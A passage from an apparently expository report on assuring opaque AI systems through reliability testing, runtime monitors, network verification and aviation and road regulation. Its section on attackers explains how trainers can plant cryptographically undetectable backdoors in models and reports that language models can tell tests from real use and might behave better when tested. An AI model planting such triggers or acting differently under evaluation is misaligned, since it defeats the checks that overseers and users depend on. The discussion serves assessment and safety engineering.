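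Engineers face the same problem when they rely on past successes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. Even if we treat every project as an equal trial, the evidence is weak. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next project fails is still one in twelve.

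John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, and she may have thought of her stated reasons after deciding. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should give roughly the kind of reasons that people give each other. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

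In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and there are several reasons to agree. A model used in a thousand courts makes the same mistake in all of them, while the mistakes of a thousand judges vary somewhat. People know from experience how others fail when they are tired or angry, for example, but have had little time to learn how neural networks fail. A defendant can also hold a judge to her stated reasons, because a higher court will read them. The charge of a double standard does not apply to Rudin's argument, since she compares opaque models with interpretable ones rather than with people. The opacity of judges is no reason to prefer a secret score to a list of three rules that does as well.

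### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure probability of p or worse, with confidence C, needs a clean record so long that such a system would rarely produce it:

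(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure for 95% confidence, and about 4.6/p for 99%. If one trial fails, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/p trials in total.

"Confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The system isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that probability also depends on how likely it seemed to be good before the test.

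| System | Target | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 1 failure in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| Road vehicle | 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | about 275 million miles |
| Aircraft flight control | 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was that it fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood 2000), showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, while showing a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,600. Testers can simulate that many demands, and they ran a test of the larger size after the plant received its licence. The tests before licensing were intensive but did not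 reflect the mix of demands the reactor would really make, so experts also had to weigh the quality of the development and an analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands but not one in 10,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety of the whole plant, which has a much simpler hard-wired backup to the software, and found the weaker figure sufficient.

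In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles. Over 5 billion miles, the human death rate would produce about 54 deaths, and a rate 20% lower would produce about 43. Chance alone commonly moves a count of that size by six or seven, so a much shorter test could not reliably detect the difference.

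Self-driving taxis have brought the smaller number within reach. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, and its fleet has kept driving since. Human drivers would average 1.4 deaths over that distance and would have none about a quarter of the time, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak evidence about the death rate. It is also unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and someone in another car died.

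Testing can establish reliability faster for more common events. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough to conclude, with about 95% confidence, that a self-driving car has them less often. In its own analyses, Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. This is encouraging, but inferring fewer deaths from it requires an assumption about how injuries and deaths are related.

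For aircraft flight controls, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But demonstrating it would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation on one aircraft, or 340 years on a thousand test rigs running at once. Aviation authorities therefore certify software without requiring it to meet a numerical failure rate.

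The amount of testing required becomes impractical only when a single failure would be a disaster. Many uses of AI need far less. A hospital willing to accept a program that misses one fracture in a hundred, for example, needs to test it on only about 300 fractures if it misses none, or on somewhat more if it misses a few.

### Two ways round the numbers

Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by extrapolating. They find and fix faults one after another, then project the improvement forward. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Early testing exposes the faults that show up often and leaves the rare ones. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years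 of running.

Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, explain the appeal of this method. If each of three versions independently fails once in a million runs, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for every version. Testers therefore have to measure how often versions fail together, and showing that this is extremely rare takes as long as showing that a single program is extremely reliable.

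Butler and Finelli conclude that people must either settle for less reliability or give up measuring it by experiment, and they like neither option. Littlewood and Strigini largely agree but distinguish reaching a level of reliability from knowing that one has reached it. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but people could know this only because very many copies had been in service for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no program needs to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

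All of this concerns ordinary software, whose authors could read its code. The same arithmetic applies to a neural network, but its testers have less other evidence to rely on when testing is not enough.

### What prior evidence adds

Littlewood and Strigini derive a formula for the chance that a system will keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing should give it a one in two chance of lasting another thousand hours, and a one in ten chance of lasting another nine thousand. Anyone who wants to conclude more needs evidence beyond the test.

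In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states how probable she thinks each failure rate is before the test, then uses the results to update those probabilities. But there are infinitely many possible failure rates, and she has evidence for only a few broad statements about them. If she fills in the rest with a convenient curve, her choice of curve may determine the answer, especially when the test produces no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, she makes only the statements she can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

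Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, and has no view about the other 10%. Under this method, she assumes that if the car misses its target, it is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver. This is a cautious assumption, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by testing.

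Her odds at the start are 9 to 1 in the car's favour. For 95% confidence she needs 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death favours the safer car very slightly. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target. Setting this factor to 19/9 gives

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

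This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs enough evidence to multiply those odds by 171. That takes 476 million miles, well above their figure.

The saving depends entirely on the 90%, so the assessor needs good reasons for that figure before the road tests begin. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that these reasons could come from a separate safety system that brings the car to a stop. Such a system can be fairly simple and need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods.

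Littlewood does a similar calculation for a reactor. In his example, the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the simple backup has any flaw. He assumes that a flawed backup fails whenever the main software does. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million, which nobody could feasibly have shown by testing the whole system.

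The assessor in these examples needs to know about the system's structure, such as which parts it has, which of them can overrule the others, and how simple the critical ones are. She does not need to know what a network's weights compute. Testing alone therefore does not provide enough evidence about the rarest disasters, but a manufacturer can supply some of the missing evidence even if the network stays opaque.

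### What the count takes for granted

The formula treats each test as a random draw from future use. This is reasonable only if the system stays the same, the test conditions match those of use, one trial does not affect the next, and nobody chooses inputs to make the system fail.

Developers often change their systems. Littlewood thinks that for safety-critical software the cautious course is to count only the trials since the last fix, because a fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. A car maker that updated its software monthly would then have to restart its count with each update.

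Zhao and colleagues calculate a milder requirement for a new version of a car whose old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because her 90% confidence in the target applied to the old version, and she now has only a comparison between the two. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city. An engineer can sometimes argue that a change to ordinary code affects only one part of the program, but retraining a network may alter every weight, which makes it harder to be 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe.

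The conditions of the test matter just as much. A bridge builder can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and infer that lighter loads are safe. Software testers usually can't make this inference, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers cannot calculate a program's reliability in one environment from measurements made in another. This makes narrow uses easier to test. A network that reads chest X-rays from one type of machine has a fairly definite range of inputs, which testers can sample. A general-purpose language model has no such range, since its users keep inventing new tasks.

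Testers also need detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference until the monitor fails, but then it can make an enormous difference. If the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake, an assessor whose log did not show the kind of mistake would want roughly ten billion more correct decisions to restore her confidence, while one whose log did show it would want about ten trillion.

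In some cases, no number of tests is enough. If the evidence leaves open that a good monitor would never intervene needlessly, a single needless intervention may mean that this monitor is not a good one, and the method requires assuming that it does. Treating all failures alike can therefore be much too optimistic, even though it looks cautious. It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. When the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

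In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the assumption of independent trials and find that, past a certain point, more trials without failure can lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose she thinks a system probably fails once in 100,000 trials, a rate she would accept. If the trials were independent, such a system would get through a million without failing only about once in 22,000 attempts, so a perfect record would be surprising. It would be less surprising from an unreliable system whose successes came in very long runs. The tests may all have been easy in the same way, for example, or the program that checks the answers may have missed some failures.

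Her confidence does not decline in this way if the system may have no faults, since a faultless system always produces a perfect record. It is reasonable to hope that a simple reactor protection program has no faults, but Salako and Zhao do not extend that hope to the software of a self-driving car.

### Attackers and recognisable tests

A system that fails on one input in a trillion is safe enough when inputs arrive by chance, but someone who knows which input that is can make the system fail deliberately.

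In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. They used digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer makes the model check for a signature hidden in small details of the input. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. A lending model with such a backdoor would treat ordinary applications normally but approve any that carried the signature, and the changes that add the signature could be too slight for a clerk to notice.

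The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and shows that such backdoors are possible, but it is no evidence that any model in use has one. It also doesn't clearly favour understanding over testing, because for certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. A buyer would probably learn more by finding out who trained the model and how, or could avoid the problem by training it herself.

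A test can also fail to show how a system behaves in use if the system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because it did not sample ordinary driving.

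Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, since test questions often look artificial. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell the two apart much more accurately than chance, though not as well as people. If a model also behaves better when its input looks like a test, it could pass all 3/p trials and still fail often in use.

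Better tests help to some extent. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached, without reading any of the software. Testers of language models can likewise draw their questions from real use. But nobody can responsibly give a model control of a real power station to test whether the model would sabotage it, and a model may be able to recognise a simulated one.

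## The view that an opaque system can be bounded from outside

A model that behaves well only during testing may still be safe to use if a separate safeguard can stop it from doing harm. Many engineers would rather work on that safeguard than on the model. They accept that nobody understands how a neural network flies an aircraft or drives a car, and they limit what it can do with a safeguard simple enough for people to understand completely. How well this works depends mostly on the operating environment, and it is much easier in the air than on the road.

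### A controller, a monitor and a fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, verified mechanism can take over from an unverified controller.

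The unverified controller in this case was the pilot. Auto GCAS could not detect whether the pilot had fainted or was looking at the wrong instrument, but this didn't matter because the aircraft was about to hit the ground either way. The same principle would apply if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

The best-known version of the design is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

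- a main controller, which does the job well but may be opaque
- a fallback controller, which does something simple and dependable, such as levelling the wings and pulling up
- a monitor, which watches the vehicle and the main controller's commands
- a switch, which determines whose command reaches the vehicle

The main controller may act only while the fallback can still recover from every state the vehicle could reach before the next check. It is not enough that nothing has gone wrong so far. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

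Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and the monitor checks its position every half second. A car with speed v and braking b needs v²/2b metres to stop, which is 40 m here. Between two checks it travels another 10 m at constant speed. The monitor must brake if the wall is less than 50 m away at a check, because by the next check the car could have less than 40 m left.

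| Assumptions | Distance at which the monitor must brake |
|---|---|
| As above | 50 m |
| A check every 0.1 seconds | 42 m |
| The controller may accelerate by 3 m/s² between checks | 57 m |
| A wet road that halves the braking | 90 m |

The third row matters for an opaque controller because constant speed was an assumption about what the controller would do, and a cautious engineer would allow for the worst it could do. Apart from that assumption, the calculation requires no knowledge of the controller. It does require detailed knowledge of the brakes, the road and the speed of the monitor's computer, so the engineers still need to understand the car's mechanism.

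Verifying a monitor and fallback has a large practical advantage over counting test miles. Engineers may have to restart the count with each software update, but they do not need to verify the monitor and fallback again when they retrain the network, provided the car itself stays the same.

Hobbs and colleagues don't regard the monitor as a substitute for confidence in the main controller, and a rough calculation shows why. If the monitor misses one dangerous command in a thousand, a network that issues such a command every 10,000 hours will cause an accident about once in ten million hours, while one that issues them hourly will cause an accident about once in a thousand hours.

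### The price of a limit

Engineers often cannot calculate every safe state of a complicated vehicle in advance, but they can have the monitor simulate the fallback from wherever the vehicle is about to be. Auto GCAS works this way, comparing the path of its recovery manoeuvre with a stored map of the terrain. This method also allows the fallback to be opaque. A black-box program generates an escape route, the monitor checks it, and the vehicle keeps the last route that passed until it has a better one.

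A limit that is too strict can make the main controller useless. If engineers have verified the car's fallback only for wet roads, the car will brake 90 m from the wall on dry roads too. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem for mobile robots by working out the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several fallbacks. Their design kept the system safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had been trained to imitate examples.

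The handover can also be rough. In the braking example, after half a second of braking the car is down to 17.5 m/s with 40.6 m left, slightly more than the new limit, so the monitor hands back control, then takes it away again half a second later. Designers can make the fallback keep control until a further condition holds. They can also use a filter that changes the controller's command as little as safety allows, so that the car slows gradually, though this takes more computation.

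The designers of Auto GCAS were particularly concerned about false alarms. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an intervention would not annoy pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A monitor that waits this long leaves little room for error, but pilots might have switched off one that intervened earlier.

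### Four conditions

The braking calculation works because someone can define the bad state, sensors can detect its approach, there is time to act, and the fallback leads to a safe state. If any of these conditions fails, a monitor can guarantee little, however well engineers understand the main controller.

Software agents are difficult to bound partly because a harmful use of someone's email account is much harder to define than hitting a wall. Vehicles can also fail in ways that a collision monitor misses. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters check for collisions and similar local dangers, but not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its journey without entering a restricted area or using up its budget. Limits may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger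 first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone.

The monitor is only as reliable as its sensors. If faulty sensor data showed an upright aircraft as upside down, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks its inputs and does not intervene when a supporting system has failed. This avoids a crash caused by the monitor but leaves the pilot without its protection.

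There must also be enough time between the first reliable sign of danger and the last moment when the fallback would work. Whether there is usually depends on physics, and a faster computer helps only a little. In the braking example, checking five times as often shortened the stopping distance by 8 m, while the wet road added 40 m.

Finally, the fallback must lead to a state the vehicle can stay in. A car can usually stop, an aeroplane can circle for a time, and a spacecraft can remain in a safe orbit.

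### Proving things about a network

A monitor treats the network as a black box. Engineers who have the weights can also try to prove before deployment that the network never gives certain outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu uses the position and speed of another aircraft to advise an unmanned aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to one side, or to report that the way is clear. Its developers first stored the right advice for each situation in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 internal units.

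Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But there are infinitely many possible encounters, and a network might give bad advice in one that falls between those simulated. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered every possible encounter.

Each of the 300 units adds up its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Someone who knew which units were passing on zero could treat the rest of the network as simple linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. The method of Katz and colleagues avoids trying most of these by working on the equations while many units are still undecided, and guessing a unit's state only when it cannot proceed otherwise. In practice, settling about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

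| What Katz and colleagues tried to prove | Result |
|---|---|
| When the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises that the way is clear (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks they checked |
| When the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for four |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | False for 35 of 36 networks |
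| When the aircraft are far apart in height, one network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time |
| When they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", another network advises "clear" or "weak left" | False |

The last result exposed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, so the engineers had asked for a property they did not need. A proof can establish only the properties someone specified, and none of these proofs establishes that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

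Such proofs can take a long time. The 41 proofs in the second row took about four and a half days of computing, and Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed bad input is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

To show that finding such an input is hard, they turned logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle requires that at least one of Ann, Bob and Cem come to dinner. Let each be 1 if they come and 0 if they don't. A unit of the kind above can compute

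y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (Ann + Bob + Cem))

which is 1 if anyone comes and 0 if nobody does. If a rule requires that someone stay away, the network uses 1 minus that person's value. A puzzle with 50 such rules becomes a network that adds up 50 values of y, and the total is 50 only if the guest list satisfies every rule. A quick method for finding an input that makes any network produce a given output would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

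This result concerns the hardest cases, and methods have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of an annual competition, in which programs had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Some of the original attempts had run for days. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it was included to test the programs' limits, so its size is little indication of what they can prove.

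Tests on networks trained to be easy to verify give a better idea of the limits. One such network classifies small pictures with 83.5% accuracy, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same pictures. For 66% of the pictures, a leading program could prove that the network's classification is right and stays right under any alteration that changes no pixel by more than 2/255 of the brightness scale. For another 6.6%, it could neither prove nor disprove this within 1,000 seconds. On a wider, slightly more accurate version of the network, the program could prove this for 60% of the pictures and reached no result for 14%.

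The properties are also narrow. In one set of questions, a program must prove that a robot's network still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. For language, the competition includes two tiny networks that classify sentences, one of which detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers the region of numbers around rephrasings that researchers generated, so a user's own phrasing might fall outside it.

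Verification programs make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers subtract 150 points for an incorrect answer and award ten for a correct one. They hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

Verification uses every weight in a network without revealing what any of them is for. The proofs for ACAS Xu show how it behaves when an intruder is directly ahead, but not how it recognises that situation. They describe its behaviour more completely than tests can, which is enough to set a limit on that behaviour if the property proved is the right one.

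### Aviation

Aviation meets the four conditions better than most fields. The terrain is fixed, and engineers have mapped it. Most large aircraft broadcast their positions, and air traffic controllers keep them well apart. If a landing guidance system can no longer locate the runway reliably, the pilot can climb away and try again. Regulators also approve each design before it enters passenger service, so they can demand evidence from its manufacturer.

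Developers of conventional aviation software show regulators which lines of code carry out each requirement, and they test those lines. A neural network has no such lines, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed what it calls learning assurance. A manufacturer must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that its data represent them, control the training process, and provide evidence that the network also works on new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. Formal proofs can supply some of this evidence. For example, Collins Aerospace contributed to the verification competition a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last. One kind of property that programs try to prove about it is the direction in which the estimate moves when readings change.

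EASA also distinguishes three levels of AI. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as part of a team, and a Level 3 system acts with a high degree of independence. More independent systems require more evidence, because the person can do less to catch a mistake.

Users of a bounded system still need some explanation of what it does. EASA also requires operational explainability, which means that users must receive understandable information about the system's results, in suitable detail and in time to act on it. This requires less than explaining the network's computation. Auto GCAS is a simple example. Pilots learn its one manoeuvre in training and see on their display when it takes over. A pilot who did not know what the aircraft was doing might fight the controls.

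These requirements are not yet final rules. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, and says on the consultation page that it aims to keep safety at its current level while responding to the EU's AI Act. The proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and the consultation was to close in February 2026. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still referred to the 2025 proposal and to a proposed third version of its guidance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rule-making in a phase that lasts until 2027.

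The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal. Its own main document, a 2024 roadmap, sets out principles rather than binding requirements. The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. This distinction matters for learning assurance because evidence about a network's training does little to show what the network may learn later.

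### Road vehicles

A wall is an unusually simple obstacle, because on a road the bad state depends on what other people do. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye extended the braking calculation to traffic by proposing rules for safe distances. Suppose the car in the example follows another at the same 20 m/s. In the worst case, it accelerates until the next check and travels 57 m in total before stopping. If the car in front brakes as hard as 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is the difference, about 32 m. Many drivers leave about 20 m, so a car that keeps a 32 m gap will often have others pulling in front of it.

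Even these rules cannot guarantee that a car never crashes, because a car with others close on every side cannot avoid one that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, which requires an agreed definition of fault as well as a definition of a crash.

Sensing is a bigger problem. Auto GCAS looks up the ground on a map, but no map shows where a child is about to run into the road. The monitor has to detect her with cameras, radar or laser scanners, usually using a neural network. Engineers may then be able to completely verify the monitor's rule, but not the network that supplies its information.

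In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so she was roughly 110 m away, more than twice the distance in the braking example. The car had plenty of time to stop, but its unreliable perception software used up that time. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept misjudging where she was going. When the software recognised the emergency, it waited one second, because its designers had worried about braking for false alarms. They had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer was driving.

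Stopping can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped after hitting her, but then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback in most cases, but nobody had established that it was safe in this one. A stationary car can also be hit from behind or delay an ambulance. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped near dark traffic lights and added to the congestion.

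### What regulators ask for instead of explanations

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, applies to cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. Amendments later allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. If the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond within about ten seconds, for example because they are asleep or distracted, the car must slow down and stop with its hazard lights on.

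The original regulation also states when a car must avoid hitting a slower one that cuts in. If the cars would collide in T seconds at their current speeds, and v is the difference in speed, the automated car must avoid the collision whenever

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

This formula is the braking calculation with both sides divided by speed, assuming braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. If the two cars' speeds differ by 10 m/s, the automated car must avoid any collision that is more than 1.2 seconds away, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. A regulator can test this on a track without knowing how the automated car's network recognises a lane change.

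Where no formula applies, the regulation relies on evidence about the manufacturer's work. The manufacturer must describe its safety concept, analyse what could go wrong, and show that it manages safety throughout the system's life. Independent assessors audit this material and test the car. The regulation does not require anyone to explain why the network steered left on a particular occasion. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, whose adoption was planned for June 2026, extend this approach and add a safety case and continued reporting from cars in service.

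A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for autonomous vehicles that contain machine learning. The manufacturer divides a broad claim, such as "the shuttle is adequately safe", into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. It also looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Suppose one claim is that the shuttle detects pedestrians at 50 m in daylight, and the evidence is a series of track tests. A test in which the shuttle missed somebody would count against the claim, whereas learning that everyone in the tests wore bright clothing would weaken the evidence for the claim without showing that it is false.

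This makes the assumptions behind a limit visible, including assumptions about perception. But a well-organised safety case can still omit a crucial fact, such as the bright clothing, if nobody thinks of it. The manufacturer who writes the case also has an interest in its success. Much therefore depends on whether the assessors are independent and competent enough to find defeaters of their own.

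### One network or several

Developers disagree about how to build the driving system itself. In a modular design, one part detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a route between them. In an end-to-end design, developers train a single network, or several together, to turn sensor data directly into driving. In 2016 Nvidia demonstrated a simple end-to-end system that steered from camera images, and Tesla and the British company Wayve have since built their systems around much larger networks.

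Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that modular systems lose information at the boundaries between modules. A list of objects may include a cyclist's position and speed but leave out her glance over the shoulder, from which an experienced driver would infer that she is about to turn. Engineers cannot list every such clue in advance, but a network trained on enough driving can learn to use many of them.

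Critics, including Mobileye, value the boundaries between modules because people can inspect what crosses them. If a modular car brakes on an empty road, engineers can find out whether it detected a pedestrian who wasn't there or planned badly around real objects. They can also test its perception separately. An end-to-end developer can train the network to display a list of objects too, but as with a post-hoc explanation, the list may not reflect what the network used to drive.

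This weakness matters less than it seems for a monitor, because the monitor needs the pedestrian's position regardless of how the driving network represents her. It could get that position from a list of objects produced by a separate perception system with different sensors, and would then work equally well with either design.

However, the separate system must fail on different occasions from the opaque one. Suppose each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. If instead all the misses occur in the worst 1% of conditions, such as heavy rain at night, each system misses one pedestrian in a hundred in those conditions. Even if failures are independent within those conditions, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters overall, a hundred times more often. Separately written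 programs failed together in much the same way in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The choice between the two designs therefore affects how well developers can correct a car more than how well they can limit it. A good monitor can stop an end-to-end car from hitting a wall, but after a near miss the developers may know only that the network chose badly. If they retrain it on similar scenes and it then passes, they may still not know whether they have removed the cause.

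## The view that transparency should rise with stakes and scope

Retraining a network without knowing why it failed is a serious risk if the network drives a car, but hardly a risk if it steers a toy. Most regulators reason in roughly this way, asking little of an opaque system whose errors do no lasting harm and wanting more transparency as the stakes and scope increase. Stakes are how severe and irreversible the harm from an error can be. Scope is how wide a range of inputs, actions and people the system's use covers.

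The main argument for this view is that transparency takes work and carries risks. Engineers have to write documentation, auditors have to read it, and a lender that explains its model publicly also informs fraudsters. If the law required a full account of every spam filter, inspectors would have less time for software that reads mammograms. EASA's three levels follow the same idea, requiring more evidence for systems that operate more independently.

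If transparency is to rise with stakes, someone has to decide which uses are dangerous and what the people involved need to know. The EU has made these decisions in law, while China has so far made most of its own in guidance.

### The EU's risk classes

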